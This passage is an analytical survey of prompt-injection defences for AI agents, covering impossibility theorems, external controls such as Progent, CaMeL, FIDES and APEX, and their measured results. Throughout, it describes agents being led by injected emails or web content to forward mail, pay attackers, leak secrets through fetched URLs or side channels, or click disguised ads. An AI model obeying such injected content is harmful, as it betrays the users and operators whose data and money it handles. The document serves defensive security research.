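A model that never obeyed instructions in data would still have to decide which claims in that data to believe. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. An agent will refuse legitimate refunds if it disregards such statements and pay fraudulent ones if it accepts them.

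A small theorem shows that an agent cannot eliminate both successful attacks and wrongful refusals if it can't distinguish an attack from an honest request. Suppose the agent has the same information, verified and unverified, in two situations. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has faked the context. The agent must act with the same probability $p$ in both, so it wrongly refuses the honest request with probability $1-p$ and carries out the attack with probability $p$. The two error probabilities add up to 1, so the agent can only reduce one by increasing the other.

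For the invoice assistant, such a pair might be an email from a supplier announcing a new bank account, and an identical email from a criminal who has taken over the supplier's mailbox. Even a more capable model couldn't tell them apart by reading them, but a phone call to the supplier would show which one is real.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish that such pairs always exist. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify, and the paper says explicitly that defences are not futile. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue informally for a broader claim, that an attacker can always construct a suitable context, because the number of possible contexts is open-ended and each means of verification covers only some of them. This claim is plausible for an assistant that reads all of a company's mail, but much less so for one that accepts only a fixed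 form.

### Undecidability

In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to filters that judge text by its meaning. People can give a model programs, or step-by-step instructions that amount to programs. Whether such a text is harmful depends on what the program does, so the theorem implies that no filter can judge every such text correctly.

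The undecidability theorem doesn't technically apply to real systems, where both text and memory are limited. One could in principle run a program with finite memory until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, though this might take impractically long. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that errs only by rejecting harmless messages. An operator could reject every program that the filter can't verify, or simply every email that contains code. For an assistant that pays invoices, losing some harmless messages this way would hardly matter.

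The second theorem, which concerns a model's outputs, does hold for text of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation, such as encryption, to its output on request, and that the recipient may know how to reverse it. It also assumes that a forbidden text remains forbidden after it is transformed. For any harmless-looking output, some transformation turns a forbidden text into exactly that output. A filter that sees only the output can't rule out that this has happened, so a filter that must never make a mistake has to permit everything or nothing.

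Glukhov and colleagues considered a user who wants forbidden content and helps to smuggle it out. The theorem is also relevant to agents that send messages, since an agent under an attacker's influence could disguise confidential data as a bland reply. It is much less relevant to payments, because the bank acts on the account number as written, and encoding can't disguise a payment to a criminal as one to a listed supplier. Glukhov and colleagues recommended access controls because they saw this as a security problem that better machine learning won't solve.

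According to *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026*, a guide from the security vendor HOL, an unreviewed working draft from Proper Tools argues that decisions about authority also become undecidable if a sufficiently expressive system bases them on its input alone. Even if this is right, a system could refuse whenever it was unsure.

### The defence trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, a preprint, consider a "wrapper" $D$ that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. A score $f(x)$ measures how badly the model behaves on prompt $x$, and the prompt is safe if the score is below a threshold $\tau$. An ideal wrapper would have three properties:

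- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It preserves usefulness, so $D(x) = x$ for every safe prompt.
- It is complete, so $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for every prompt.

They prove that no wrapper has all three properties if $f$ is continuous, some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece.

For example, let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with $f(x) = x$ and $\tau = 0.5$. The wrapper has to leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it has to leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 isn't below the threshold, so the wrapper isn't complete. The general proof uses the same idea. The researchers also checked their theory with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it can't show that real prompts satisfy those assumptions.

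The theorem does not apply to a wrapper that can jump. In the example, such a wrapper can send every number from 0.5 upwards to 0 and leave the rest unchanged. A classifier that blocks everything above a cut-off jumps in the same way. The preprint's introduction lists input classifiers among the defences with the wrapper structure, but the preprint's list of exceptions includes blocklists and discrete classifiers. Bhatt and colleagues also exempt model training, changes to a model's architecture, output filters, human review and systems with several components.

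The jumping wrapper works only because it is given every prompt's true score. Real classifiers have to estimate that score from the text, and attackers beat them by finding text that they score incorrectly. So the trilemma doesn't explain why the classifiers in the Nasr tests failed, and avoiding it wouldn't have prevented those failures.

Text is discrete, so one email can't change continuously into another. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues instead prove that a complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone must turn two different prompts into the same one. The safe text that replaces an attack is itself a possible prompt, which the wrapper leaves unchanged, so both end up as the same text. This is harmless, except that people can spot the attacks later only if the system logs emails before the wrapper rewrites them.

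The basic theorem guarantees only a failure exactly at the threshold, where the model's behaviour may be perfectly acceptable, a case the researchers call "true but harmless". For a whole region of prompts to stay unsafe, the score must rise more steeply near the boundary than the wrapper can bring it down. The researchers tested this on a map of 82 types of prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 66 of them unsafe. With a smooth simulated wrapper, they predicted that at least three types would remain unsafe. All three did, along with 65 others. With simulated wrappers that could jump, the number of unsafe types fell as the permitted jumps grew, eventually to zero.

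### Filters that run faster than the model

A filter might exist in principle but need too much computation to be practical. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind using time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a long, predetermined amount of computation to solve. If such puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of malicious prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent source. Roughly, the malicious prompts hide a request that the model has time to uncover but the filter does not.

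The theorem shows that at least one such model exists, but it doesn't cover every model. The researchers built theirs for the proof and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that weaknesses that look contrived have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. This is a fair warning, but it isn't evidence that any commercial model behaves like theirs.

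The theorem's other assumptions leave more room for a defence. The theorem does not cover a filter as slow as the model. Ball and colleagues consider such a filter pointless because it could replace the model, but a company might reasonably pay for a second large model to check what the first one reads. The theorem also assumes that innocent prompts are varied. If suppliers could send only a code from a short list, an attacker would have almost nowhere to hide a request.

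A companion theorem about output filters uses another specially constructed model and a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can check directly. The researchers note that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. For example, a filter can easily check whether an account number is on a list. Their conclusion that safety "cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals" is therefore too broad for agents, whose actions are often much easier to check than their text.

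### From "no perfect filter" to "no secure agent"

Someone who has read only the titles of these papers might argue as follows about the invoice assistant:

1. Every filter lets some malicious email through.
2. An attacker can find one that gets past this assistant's filter.
3. The assistant will then follow his instructions.
4. So he can make the assistant pay him.

Even if the first step is true, the second doesn't follow, because an input can exist without anyone being able to find it. The success of adaptive attacks still makes the second step a sensible assumption. The third depends on the model. But the fourth fails even if the first three are true. The attacker's account isn't on the list of approved payees, so the payment software rejects the payment even if he has completely fooled the model. None of the theorems limits this check, which only compares an account number with a list.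 He might still get the assistant to pay a listed supplier too early or too much, so "no agent can be secured" and "this agent is secure" are too vague to be useful until someone specifies which harm is meant.

A low measured rate of successful attacks doesn't refute the theorems, which establish only that a filter doesn't always work. Whether it usually works is a separate question, which only measurement can answer. No attack succeeded in 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 in the browser with safeguards on, but this is consistent with the theorems. Suppose a filter fails on one email in a billion. A test with a million randomly chosen emails would find no failures 99.9 per cent of the time. Attackers don't choose their emails at random, so they could succeed more often than such a test suggests.

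Researchers can also conclude too quickly that a theorem doesn't apply. Bhatt and colleagues found no prompts above their threshold for GPT-5 Mini, so they concluded that the trilemma didn't apply to it and predicted that the defence would not fail. Nasr and colleagues tested for injected actions rather than harmful answers, and their attacks succeeded against the same model in 75 per cent of scenarios. Even when a theorem doesn't apply to a defence, the defence can be useless. The trilemma doesn't apply to a list of banned phrases, because the list is discontinuous, but an attacker can get past it by rewording his email.

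## What controls outside the model prove, and under which assumptions

The list of approved payees works even when an email completely fools the model. Researchers have extended this kind of check to agents with many tools, and for some designs they have proved that certain attacks can't succeed. Each proof covers a particular kind of harm and depends on the operator getting certain things right.

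### Rules on tool calls

Security engineers have used components like the policy monitor since the 1970s and call them reference monitors. Narisetty and colleagues cite three requirements that J. P. Anderson set in 1972: every access must go through the monitor, nobody can tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify.

*Progent* (2025) describes a monitor of this kind for agents. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that match. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. For the invoice assistant, one rule might allow payments below the cap to listed accounts. If no rule covers forwarding mail, an injected instruction to forward the mailbox will fail.

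The right policy depends on the task, and an operator can't write one in advance for everything a user might ask. Progent therefore has a language model write the policy and update it at each step as new information arrives. Some of that information comes from tool results, which an attacker may have written. Progent guarantees that the agent's tool calls obey the current policy, but not that the policy is right for the task.

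### A plan fixed before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also controls how the agent chooses its calls. It builds on Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and a second, quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design in detail. An invoice assistant built this way would work as follows:

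1. The planning model receives the bookkeeper's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short Python program that searches this month's mail, extracts the account, amount and due date from each invoice, and pays the ones that are due.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the emails as variables, and the planning model never sees them.
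3. When the program needs to know what an email says, it passes the email to the quarantined model, which returns the requested values. An instruction in the email may corrupt those values, but the quarantined model has no tools with which to carry it out.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a security policy. For example, a policy might refuse to email private data to anyone without the right to read it.

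The first three steps provide what Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity. The agent can only follow the program, and the program depends only on trusted information. No email can make the assistant forward the mailbox, however it is worded, because the program has no forwarding step.

An email can still supply a wrong amount or affect which of the program's branches runs. The labels are meant to catch bad values, but every amount the invoice assistant pays comes from an email, so a policy that blocked such amounts would block every payment. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks like this, in which an action has to depend on untrusted data, the deepest open problem in the area. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the action.

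According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes injections that only affect text, such as a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary. The paper also demonstrates two working side channels, which let information escape without passing through a checked flow, and discusses a third based on timing. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, note that CaMeL has no theorem showing that its tracking of labels is sound, and that the CaMeL paper calls formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. CaMeL's guarantee therefore comes from an argument about its design, and nobody has proved it for the system as a whole.

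### Noninterference

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a planner that enforces information-flow control and can hide selected content from the model. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES comes with a theorem, which Garby and colleagues describe as noninterference for one particular agent loop.

Noninterference is the classical standard for systems that handle secrets. Let $\text{Act}(r)$ be what an attacker sends during a run $r$, and $\text{Obs}(r)$ what he observes. An agent is noninterferent if, for any two runs $r_1$ and $r_2$,

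$$\text{Act}(r_1)=\text{Act}(r_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;\text{Obs}(r_1)=\text{Obs}(r_2),$$

however much the user's private data differ between the two. An attacker who sends the same emails always receives the same replies, so he learns nothing about the data. The same idea also works for trust. In that version, nothing an outsider writes may affect the agent's important actions.

Most useful agents break one version or the other. An assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times has to reveal private data to strangers. An assistant that pays invoices sent by email must let those emails influence its payments. The traditional remedy is declassification, in which someone writes a policy listing what the system may release, but each task needs its own policy.

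FIDES relaxes its secrecy guarantee to stay usable. It doesn't track how secrets affect which steps the agent takes. It also has an option that lets through values that have only a few possibilities, such as yes or no, though this was switched off in its authors' tests. Garby and colleagues don't object to either choice, but they point out that a reviewer of a given run can't tell an intended release from a leak.

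LLMBDA is a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and exceptions to the label rules appear in the program as an explicit "endorse" step. A proof verified in Lean shows that a form of noninterference holds for every program in the language, including programs that generate and run new code. Endorsing a value as trusted does not weaken the secrecy guarantee. As with most such theorems, a program can still leak information by whether it finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMBDA resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

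### Relative security

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, avoids writing a release policy by comparing the agent with an imaginary one. This reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted content. Call two possible secrets $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ a leak if the attacker can send the same content in both cases and observe different results. The agent is relatively secure if

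$$\text{leak}_{\text{agent}}(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;\text{leak}_{\text{reference}}(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

for every pair of secrets. The attacker may send the reference agent something different to get the same information. What matters is whether prompt injection lets him distinguish secrets that he couldn't have distinguished by using the agent as intended.

In Leaky Summariser, one of the small examples Dongol uses to illustrate the definition, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, and the email contains an instruction to fetch an address on the attacker's server with the account number included. If the model follows it, the attacker can read the number in his server's records. Alice's plan doesn't include fetching pages, so the reference agent would have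 revealed nothing. Because her agent can leak the number, it isn't relatively secure.

Fenced Summariser is the same agent with one extra rule, called a fence. As soon as the agent reads untrusted content, the monitor revokes its permission to fetch pages. The model may still try to fetch a page as the email instructs, but the monitor blocks the call, so the attacker sees nothing.

In the Meeting Reply example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email tells the agent to send the calendar but doesn't request a meeting, and the agent obeys. This violates noninterference and Alice's instructions, but it is relatively secure because the attacker could have got the same calendar by requesting a meeting. In the Reset Code example, the agent also holds a private reset code from another task, and an injected instruction makes it include the code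 in its reply. This violates relative security because no genuine request would have revealed the code.

The definition of relative security can be too weak. Suppose an agent lets an outsider guess a PIN once and tells him whether he was right. If an injection makes the agent send him the whole PIN, it still counts as relatively secure, because for any two PINs, the outsider could already have told them apart with some guess. Dongol defines a stricter, uniform version under which this agent does not count as secure.

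An agent judged secure can also become insecure when it gains a tool. Leaky Summariser is secure with only the inbox or only the fetch tool, but leaks with both. So an operator can't conclude that a set of tools is safe by checking each one separately.

### The fence theorem

Dongol's main theorem generalises Fenced Summariser. It proves that an agent with a fence is relatively secure whatever its plan and whatever wording the attacker chooses, under these conditions:

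- The agent follows a plan that a trusted planner fixed before it read any untrusted content.
- When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor revokes every tool that an injection could call.
- No later trusted input gives those tools back. If the agent regained a tool with the old email still in its context, the email could use it.
- Each injection causes a single tool call in place of the plan's next step. The call can include any secret the agent holds.
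- The times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance, so they don't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that reach him, but not their timing. The comparison also leaves out differences in how many reach him.
- The run ends. For an agent that runs forever, the theorem needs the further condition that the model doesn't obey injections forever.

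The proof shows that injected calls change nothing the attacker can see. Each time the model follows an injected instruction, the monitor blocks the resulting call and the reference agent waits. Both agents then continue with the same plan. This also establishes the stricter, uniform version, so the PIN problem doesn't arise. Dongol used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help generate the proofs, and the Isabelle proof checker verified all of them.

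Dongol lists seven assumptions about deployment. A trusted interpreter has to run the plan, and every tool call and untrusted read has to go through the monitor. Untrusted content may enter the model's context only after the monitor has allowed the read. The attacker must not be able to see any trace of refused calls or of the agent's internal steps. Displaying a summary could break this rule if the summary loaded an image from the attacker's server. A new session has to clear everything the model retained from earlier content. The attacker must also be unable to write to any source that the system trusts, so the system cannot trust a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders.

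The theorem also doesn't cover tools whose answers depend on the query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. It doesn't cover agents that choose each call as they go, either. The invoice assistant as first described is one of these agents, so its operator would have to rebuild it around a fixed plan before the theorem could apply.

Relative security doesn't cover harmful actions that leak nothing. If an unfenced assistant obeys an email and pays £500 into the attacker's account, the attacker receives £500 whatever the company's private data are. He learns nothing about the data, so the attack doesn't count against the agent's relative security. A fence that revoked the payment tool would prevent this payment, but it would also stop the assistant from paying invoices. The reference agent runs under the same monitor, so relative security doesn't measure this loss of function, and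 even an agent whose monitor refuses every call is relatively secure.

### When the assumptions fail

The guarantees of controls outside the model generally depend on five assumptions: the labels are correct, every action goes through the check (complete mediation), the policy is correct, the planner is trustworthy, and there are no side channels. Researchers have found cases where each assumption fails.

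#### Wrong labels

Labels that mark text as trusted or untrusted are easy to get wrong on web pages, where the site's own text appears alongside comments and reviews from strangers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) replaces each untrusted region with a placeholder. If the agent needs information about the hidden text, it queries a quarantined model, which can return only yes or no, a number, a date or an option from a fixed list. When the labels were correct, no attack succeeded in the paper's tests on GitLab, a site for managing code.

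In a further test, a single element, the description of a reported issue, was deliberately mislabelled as trusted. This left the agent relying on the model's own resistance to injection. Attacks now succeeded 6 per cent of the time (plus or minus 5 points), compared with 17 per cent (plus or minus 8) for an undefended agent.

Nikolić and colleagues also had a language model infer the labels from each page's structure, with the text removed so that it couldn't mislead the model. They report that the model missed about 10 per cent of the groups of untrusted elements on GitLab, 7 per cent on Booking.com and none on Reddit. How a system handles unlabelled items also matters. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats them as trusted.

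#### Incomplete mediation

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three restrict which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are authorised. Checking the format of the arguments can confirm that an account number is well formed, but not whose account it is.

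In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a scripted model output containing a tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code ran the call against a mock payment system. His own monitor, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list of allowed accounts. He doesn't claim to have broken into any product, and developers can add such a check themselves. But an operator who assumes LangChain already has one doesn't get the guarantee about payees.

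#### A faulty policy

An early version of ScopeGate had a coding error in its payment ceiling rule, although the operator's intention was correct. A payment bypassed the ceiling if its amount was NaN, a value that software uses for "not a number". Every greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so the monitor didn't block the payment as above the ceiling. The corrected rule requires a finite number within the permitted range.

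A policy can also leak information even when it is enforced exactly as written. In one of Dongol's examples, the monitor allows the agent to fetch only a single newsletter page. An injection could make the agent fetch that page if a secret is 0 and try a forbidden page otherwise. The permitted call doesn't contain the secret, but an attacker who can see whether the call happened learns whether the secret is 0.

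#### A planner that reads the attacker's text

CaMeL's planning model can be trusted only if its input is trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each separately protected by CaMeL: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. They asked the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a malicious instruction. The first two agents followed the same programs as they would have without the attack. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The notification agent's planner then wrote a program that sent the data to Julie and also emailed it to an outsider.

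No agent broke its own guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that every system of two or more such agents has this weakness if it includes a tool that returns untrusted data and users can make fairly ordinary requests. They removed the weakness by making agents pass instructions and data to each other through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with separately protected agents and 0.0 per cent with separate channels. The attacks were fixed in advance, and one of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted all of them without any protection. Even without an attacker, a planner can misread the user's request.

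#### Side channels

Labels normally follow data from one variable to another, but a program can also leak information through its branches. Dongol describes a program that sends an attacker 1 or 0 depending on the contents of a private note. Both numbers are public, so each passes the label check, yet the attacker learns something about the note. CaMeL has a strict mode that also gives each value the labels of the conditions it depends on.

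Garby and colleagues found a gap in this kind of tracking. For example, a program starts with two flags, both true and both public. If an account balance exceeds a threshold, the program sets the first flag to false. If the first flag is still true, the program sets the second to false. Finally, it sends an email if the second flag is true.

With a high balance, the program skips the step that would have changed the second flag. CaMeL updates labels only for variables that change on the branch taken, so the second flag stays true and is still labeled public, and the program sends the email, which it doesn't do when the balance is low. A label can therefore be wrong even though every line was checked, although the attacker can't simply insert this code, because the planner writes the program without reading his text.

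They found another leak outside the interpreter, in an ordinary loop that reruns the program after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt reveals at most one yes-or-no answer about the secret. That might be tolerable once, but nothing tracks the total over many attempts, and twenty answers are enough to identify any whole number up to a million.

### Testing Progent against an attacker who adapts

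Adaptive attacks broke most of the model-level defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, but few researchers have tested controls outside the model this way. Progent reports success rates of roughly 0.5 to 4.2 per cent for adaptive attacks on its own system. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the security vendor LaunchSafe, repeated the test on Progent with a much weaker agent, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. The same model wrote and updated Progent's policy.

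They ran the experiment three times, using eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites. The standard attack came from the benchmark itself. The adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a harmless, pre-approved step to try to get the policy-writing model to permit it. The table gives averages over the three runs. Its last two columns show the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack.

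| Suite | Attack success, no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better overall than the standard one. But Narisetty and colleagues don't call this proof that such controls hold. They tested only one defence, one weak model and one kind of adaptive attack. They didn't use a white-box search for better attack wording or try to reach the attacker's goal using only tools the policy already allowed. The task sample was small, they left out the travel suite because the model got stuck in long loops, and the results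 haven't been peer-reviewed.

The adaptive attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the instruction sound harmless also made the agent less likely to follow it. In banking, the suite closest to the invoice assistant, the attack's success rate rose from 1.9 to 3.7 per cent. They dismiss the rise as within one standard deviation, although it is larger than both deviations they report (0.7 and 1.3 points). The rise could still be due to chance because there were so few tasks.

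Progent's check is deterministic, so unless the software had a bug, the policy must have allowed the calls that the successful attacks used. The weak point is probably the model that writes the policy, and the experiment used a weak model for this.

*INFUSE* (October 2026), a newer independent benchmark, had much less favourable results. It tested Progent and a CaMeL-style control on five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task for each. Attack success with either control was indistinguishable from attack success with no defence, and only a model-level defence gave a measurable improvement. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations of the controls, which worked at the level of the shell, the program that runs typed commands. One plausible explanation is that a shell can do almost anything, so permitting an agent to use it rules out very few actions. The result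 doesn't refute either original design, but it shows that an operator can install a control of this kind and get no measurable protection.

### The cost in usefulness

In the reproduction, Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, and to 25.8 per cent under the adaptive attack. The share didn't fall for banking tasks, but it roughly halved in the other two suites. The agent also needed roughly 15 times as many model calls per task. In *INFUSE*, Progent reduced usefulness by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models measured.

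How much CaMeL reduces an agent's performance depends heavily on how it is set up. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from the CaMeL paper of 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack, against 84 per cent without the defence, with nearly three times as many tokens used. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a larger loss in their multi-agent tests, averaging 21.6 percentage points across five models on a set of industrial tasks and 13.4 points for the two strongest. This is partly because the planner has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format before the agents could do reasonably well.

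Masking untrusted content on web pages cost less. Nikolić and colleagues found that agents with this defense completed about as many tasks as undefended ones on ten purpose-built websites, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. But some tasks on GitLab needed free text from a stranger, such as a contributor's name or email address, which the quarantined model wasn't allowed to return. The agent could finish those tasks only if the user approved the text first.

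Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with a fixed plan but no security policies, so the losses they report don't include any caused by checking labels at each call. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without those checks, CaMeL still stops an email from adding a new step to the plan, but it doesn't stop a planned payment from going to an account number that came from the email.

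## Untrusted content that sways a permitted action

Suppose every control described so far works. The assistant follows a fixed plan, no email can add a step to it, and the payment software checks every payee. The emails still supply the amounts, because the bookkeeper asked the assistant to pay what her suppliers bill. If an email gives a false amount, the assistant will probably pay it, even though the email contains no instruction.

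### Instructions and influence

Semantic influence changes what an agent does without an injected instruction, such as one to forward the mailbox. A false total on an invoice, a slanted product review or a report with invented figures can be enough. The agent still does what its user asked, but it relies on bad information.

For example, a buyer asks an agent to order from whichever of two suppliers has the higher average rating. Supplier A has 20 genuine reviews averaging 4.2 stars, and supplier B has 20 averaging 3.8. Eleven fake five-star reviews raise B's average to 4.23, so the agent orders from B. It has read the page and done the arithmetic correctly, and it has carried out the request.

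Blocking all influence from the page would prevent this, but it would also make tasks such as summarizing the page impossible, because a useful summary depends on the page. Even policies that block only some flows can reduce how many tasks an agent completes. TypeGuard, which type-checks an agent's programs against security policies, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on, according to results cited by Garby and colleagues. Its developers observed that many of the tasks involve flows "that no secure policy would admit".

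A designer therefore has to decide which uses of untrusted data to accept. In information-flow control, accepting such a use is called endorsement. By making the request, the bookkeeper endorses taking the payment amount from the supplier's invoice, but not from a stranger's email about the supplier.

### The APEX division

*APEX* (2026), a preprint from Tsinghua University and eight other institutions, builds a defence on this distinction. However an injection arrives, it causes outside harm only when the agent acts on its environment or releases output. The preprint calls this point the execution boundary, and divides the attacks that reach it into three classes:

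- **Unauthorised effects.** The user's task doesn't permit the action, or doesn't permit one of its arguments. An email that gets the invoice assistant to forward the mailbox belongs here.
- **Authorised effects that use unendorsed information.** The task permits the action, but information has reached it by a route the task doesn't endorse. The assistant might pay a listed supplier an amount that it found in a stranger's email.
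- **Effects endorsed on both counts yet harmful.** A listed supplier inflates a bill, and the assistant pays the amount on the supplier's own invoice, as the bookkeeper asked.

In symbols, the attacks on a task $q$ are a union of three sets that don't overlap:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{adv}} = \mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}} \;\dot\cup\; \mathcal{A}_{\text{infl}} \;\dot\cup\; \mathcal{U}_q.$$

The boundaries between the sets depend on the request. If the bookkeeper had told the assistant to pay whatever amounts it found in her inbox, she would have endorsed the stranger's figure too, and the same payment would move from $\mathcal{A}_{\text{infl}}$ to $\mathcal{U}_q$. A vague request therefore makes $\mathcal{U}_q$ larger.

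### Two checks before each action

Before the agent reads anything untrusted, APEX turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and states where each argument may come from. For the invoice assistant, the contract might require the payee and the amount to come from the same supplier invoice, and that invoice to be due in the current month. The contract doesn't fix the order of the agent's steps, so it is less restrictive than a CaMeL plan.

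The first check, WRAP, deals with unauthorised effects. When the agent proposes an action, WRAP looks for a clause that permits it and works backwards to the sources the clause names. It then uses its records of earlier tool calls to work out which values the contract allows, and refuses the action if a proposed value isn't among them. The records show what each tool returned, but the returned text can't grant permission.

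The preprint proves that WRAP rejects every unauthorised effect under three assumptions: the contract matches the user's request, the records are faithful, and a model chooses correctly wherever several values would satisfy a clause. Because of the last assumption, the guarantee still depends on the model's judgement. For example, if two invoices could both be "the one from the printer", a model decides which one the bookkeeper meant.

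The second check, PLANT, is meant to detect when an agent uses information the task didn't endorse. It replaces a piece of untrusted content that the task doesn't need with a unique random token, or adds to a list a decoy that the contract's selection rule would discard. An honest run never uses either in an action, so if one appears in a proposed payment, APEX stops the payment. Where PLANT can't insert either without disrupting the task, it does nothing, and APEX relies on WRAP instead.

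The researchers compared APEX with 13 other defences on six benchmarks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both the agent and the defender. With APEX, attacks succeeded in no test cases on five benchmarks and in 0.56 per cent on the sixth. The improvement was small on AgentDojo, where several existing defences already held attack success below 1 per cent. It was much larger on ASB-OPI, which gives the agent attacker-controlled tools alongside the ones it needs. Attack success on that benchmark was 59.80 per cent without a defence, between 9.80 and 51.13 per cent with the eight other defences tested, and zero with APEX. The agent using APEX still completed 85.05 per cent of user tasks under attack.

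The attack success rate against APEX also stayed at zero under three kinds of adaptive attack, tested on the subsets of cases where those attacks could be used. On the same cases, the adaptive attacks raised the success rate against an undefended agent by 22 to 45 percentage points, so they were not weak. No outside group has yet repeated the test.

Switching off one check at a time shows that most attacks in the benchmarks tried to cause an action the user never authorised, and that few got past WRAP by corrupting a permitted one. Without WRAP, attack success on ASB-OPI rose to 57.60 per cent, while removing PLANT made no difference. PLANT mattered more on MCPTox, where attackers poison tool descriptions, but only 6.45 per cent of attacks succeeded without it. For a third benchmark, SkillInject, the preprint gives this figure as 3.33 per cent in its table and 6.45 per cent in its text.

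The zeros are weak evidence about harmful effects that the user's task fully authorises. *APEX* places these outside its threat model. In its example, a user asks an agent to answer an email based on the thread, and the attacker controls only what the reply says. The gap is in the user's own authorisation, so a contract compiled faithfully from her request will permit the reply. Closing the gap requires an extra content policy written for that task. This is a fair limit for a general-purpose defence, but an operator can't apply the "0%" to an inflated bill.

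A contract also can't fully express a request such as "execute the TODOs in this email", because the user is letting the email's contents determine the actions. The researchers suggest explicitly limiting who may give such instructions and which actions they may authorise, and requiring the user's approval to change those limits.

### Steering inside a fixed plan

A plan fixed in advance usually contains branches, and untrusted data can affect which branch runs, as Peters-Gill and colleagues note about CaMeL. This matters little for a plan with a handful of steps, but much more for computer-use agents, which work by looking at a screen and clicking.

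Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that work from a screen. The planning model has no access to the screen, so its plan must specify in advance what to do in each situation that might arise, such as a cookie notice covering the page. At run time, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, another quarantined model checks whether the description fits the expected situation, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Many of those branches depend on what the screen appears to show.

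The researchers call the resulting attack branch steering. The attacker changes what is on the screen so that the vision model outputs something false, and the interpreter then takes an approved branch that suits the attacker. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on a site the attacker controlled. The attacker didn't need to know the details of the user's task, since almost any browsing plan would include that step.

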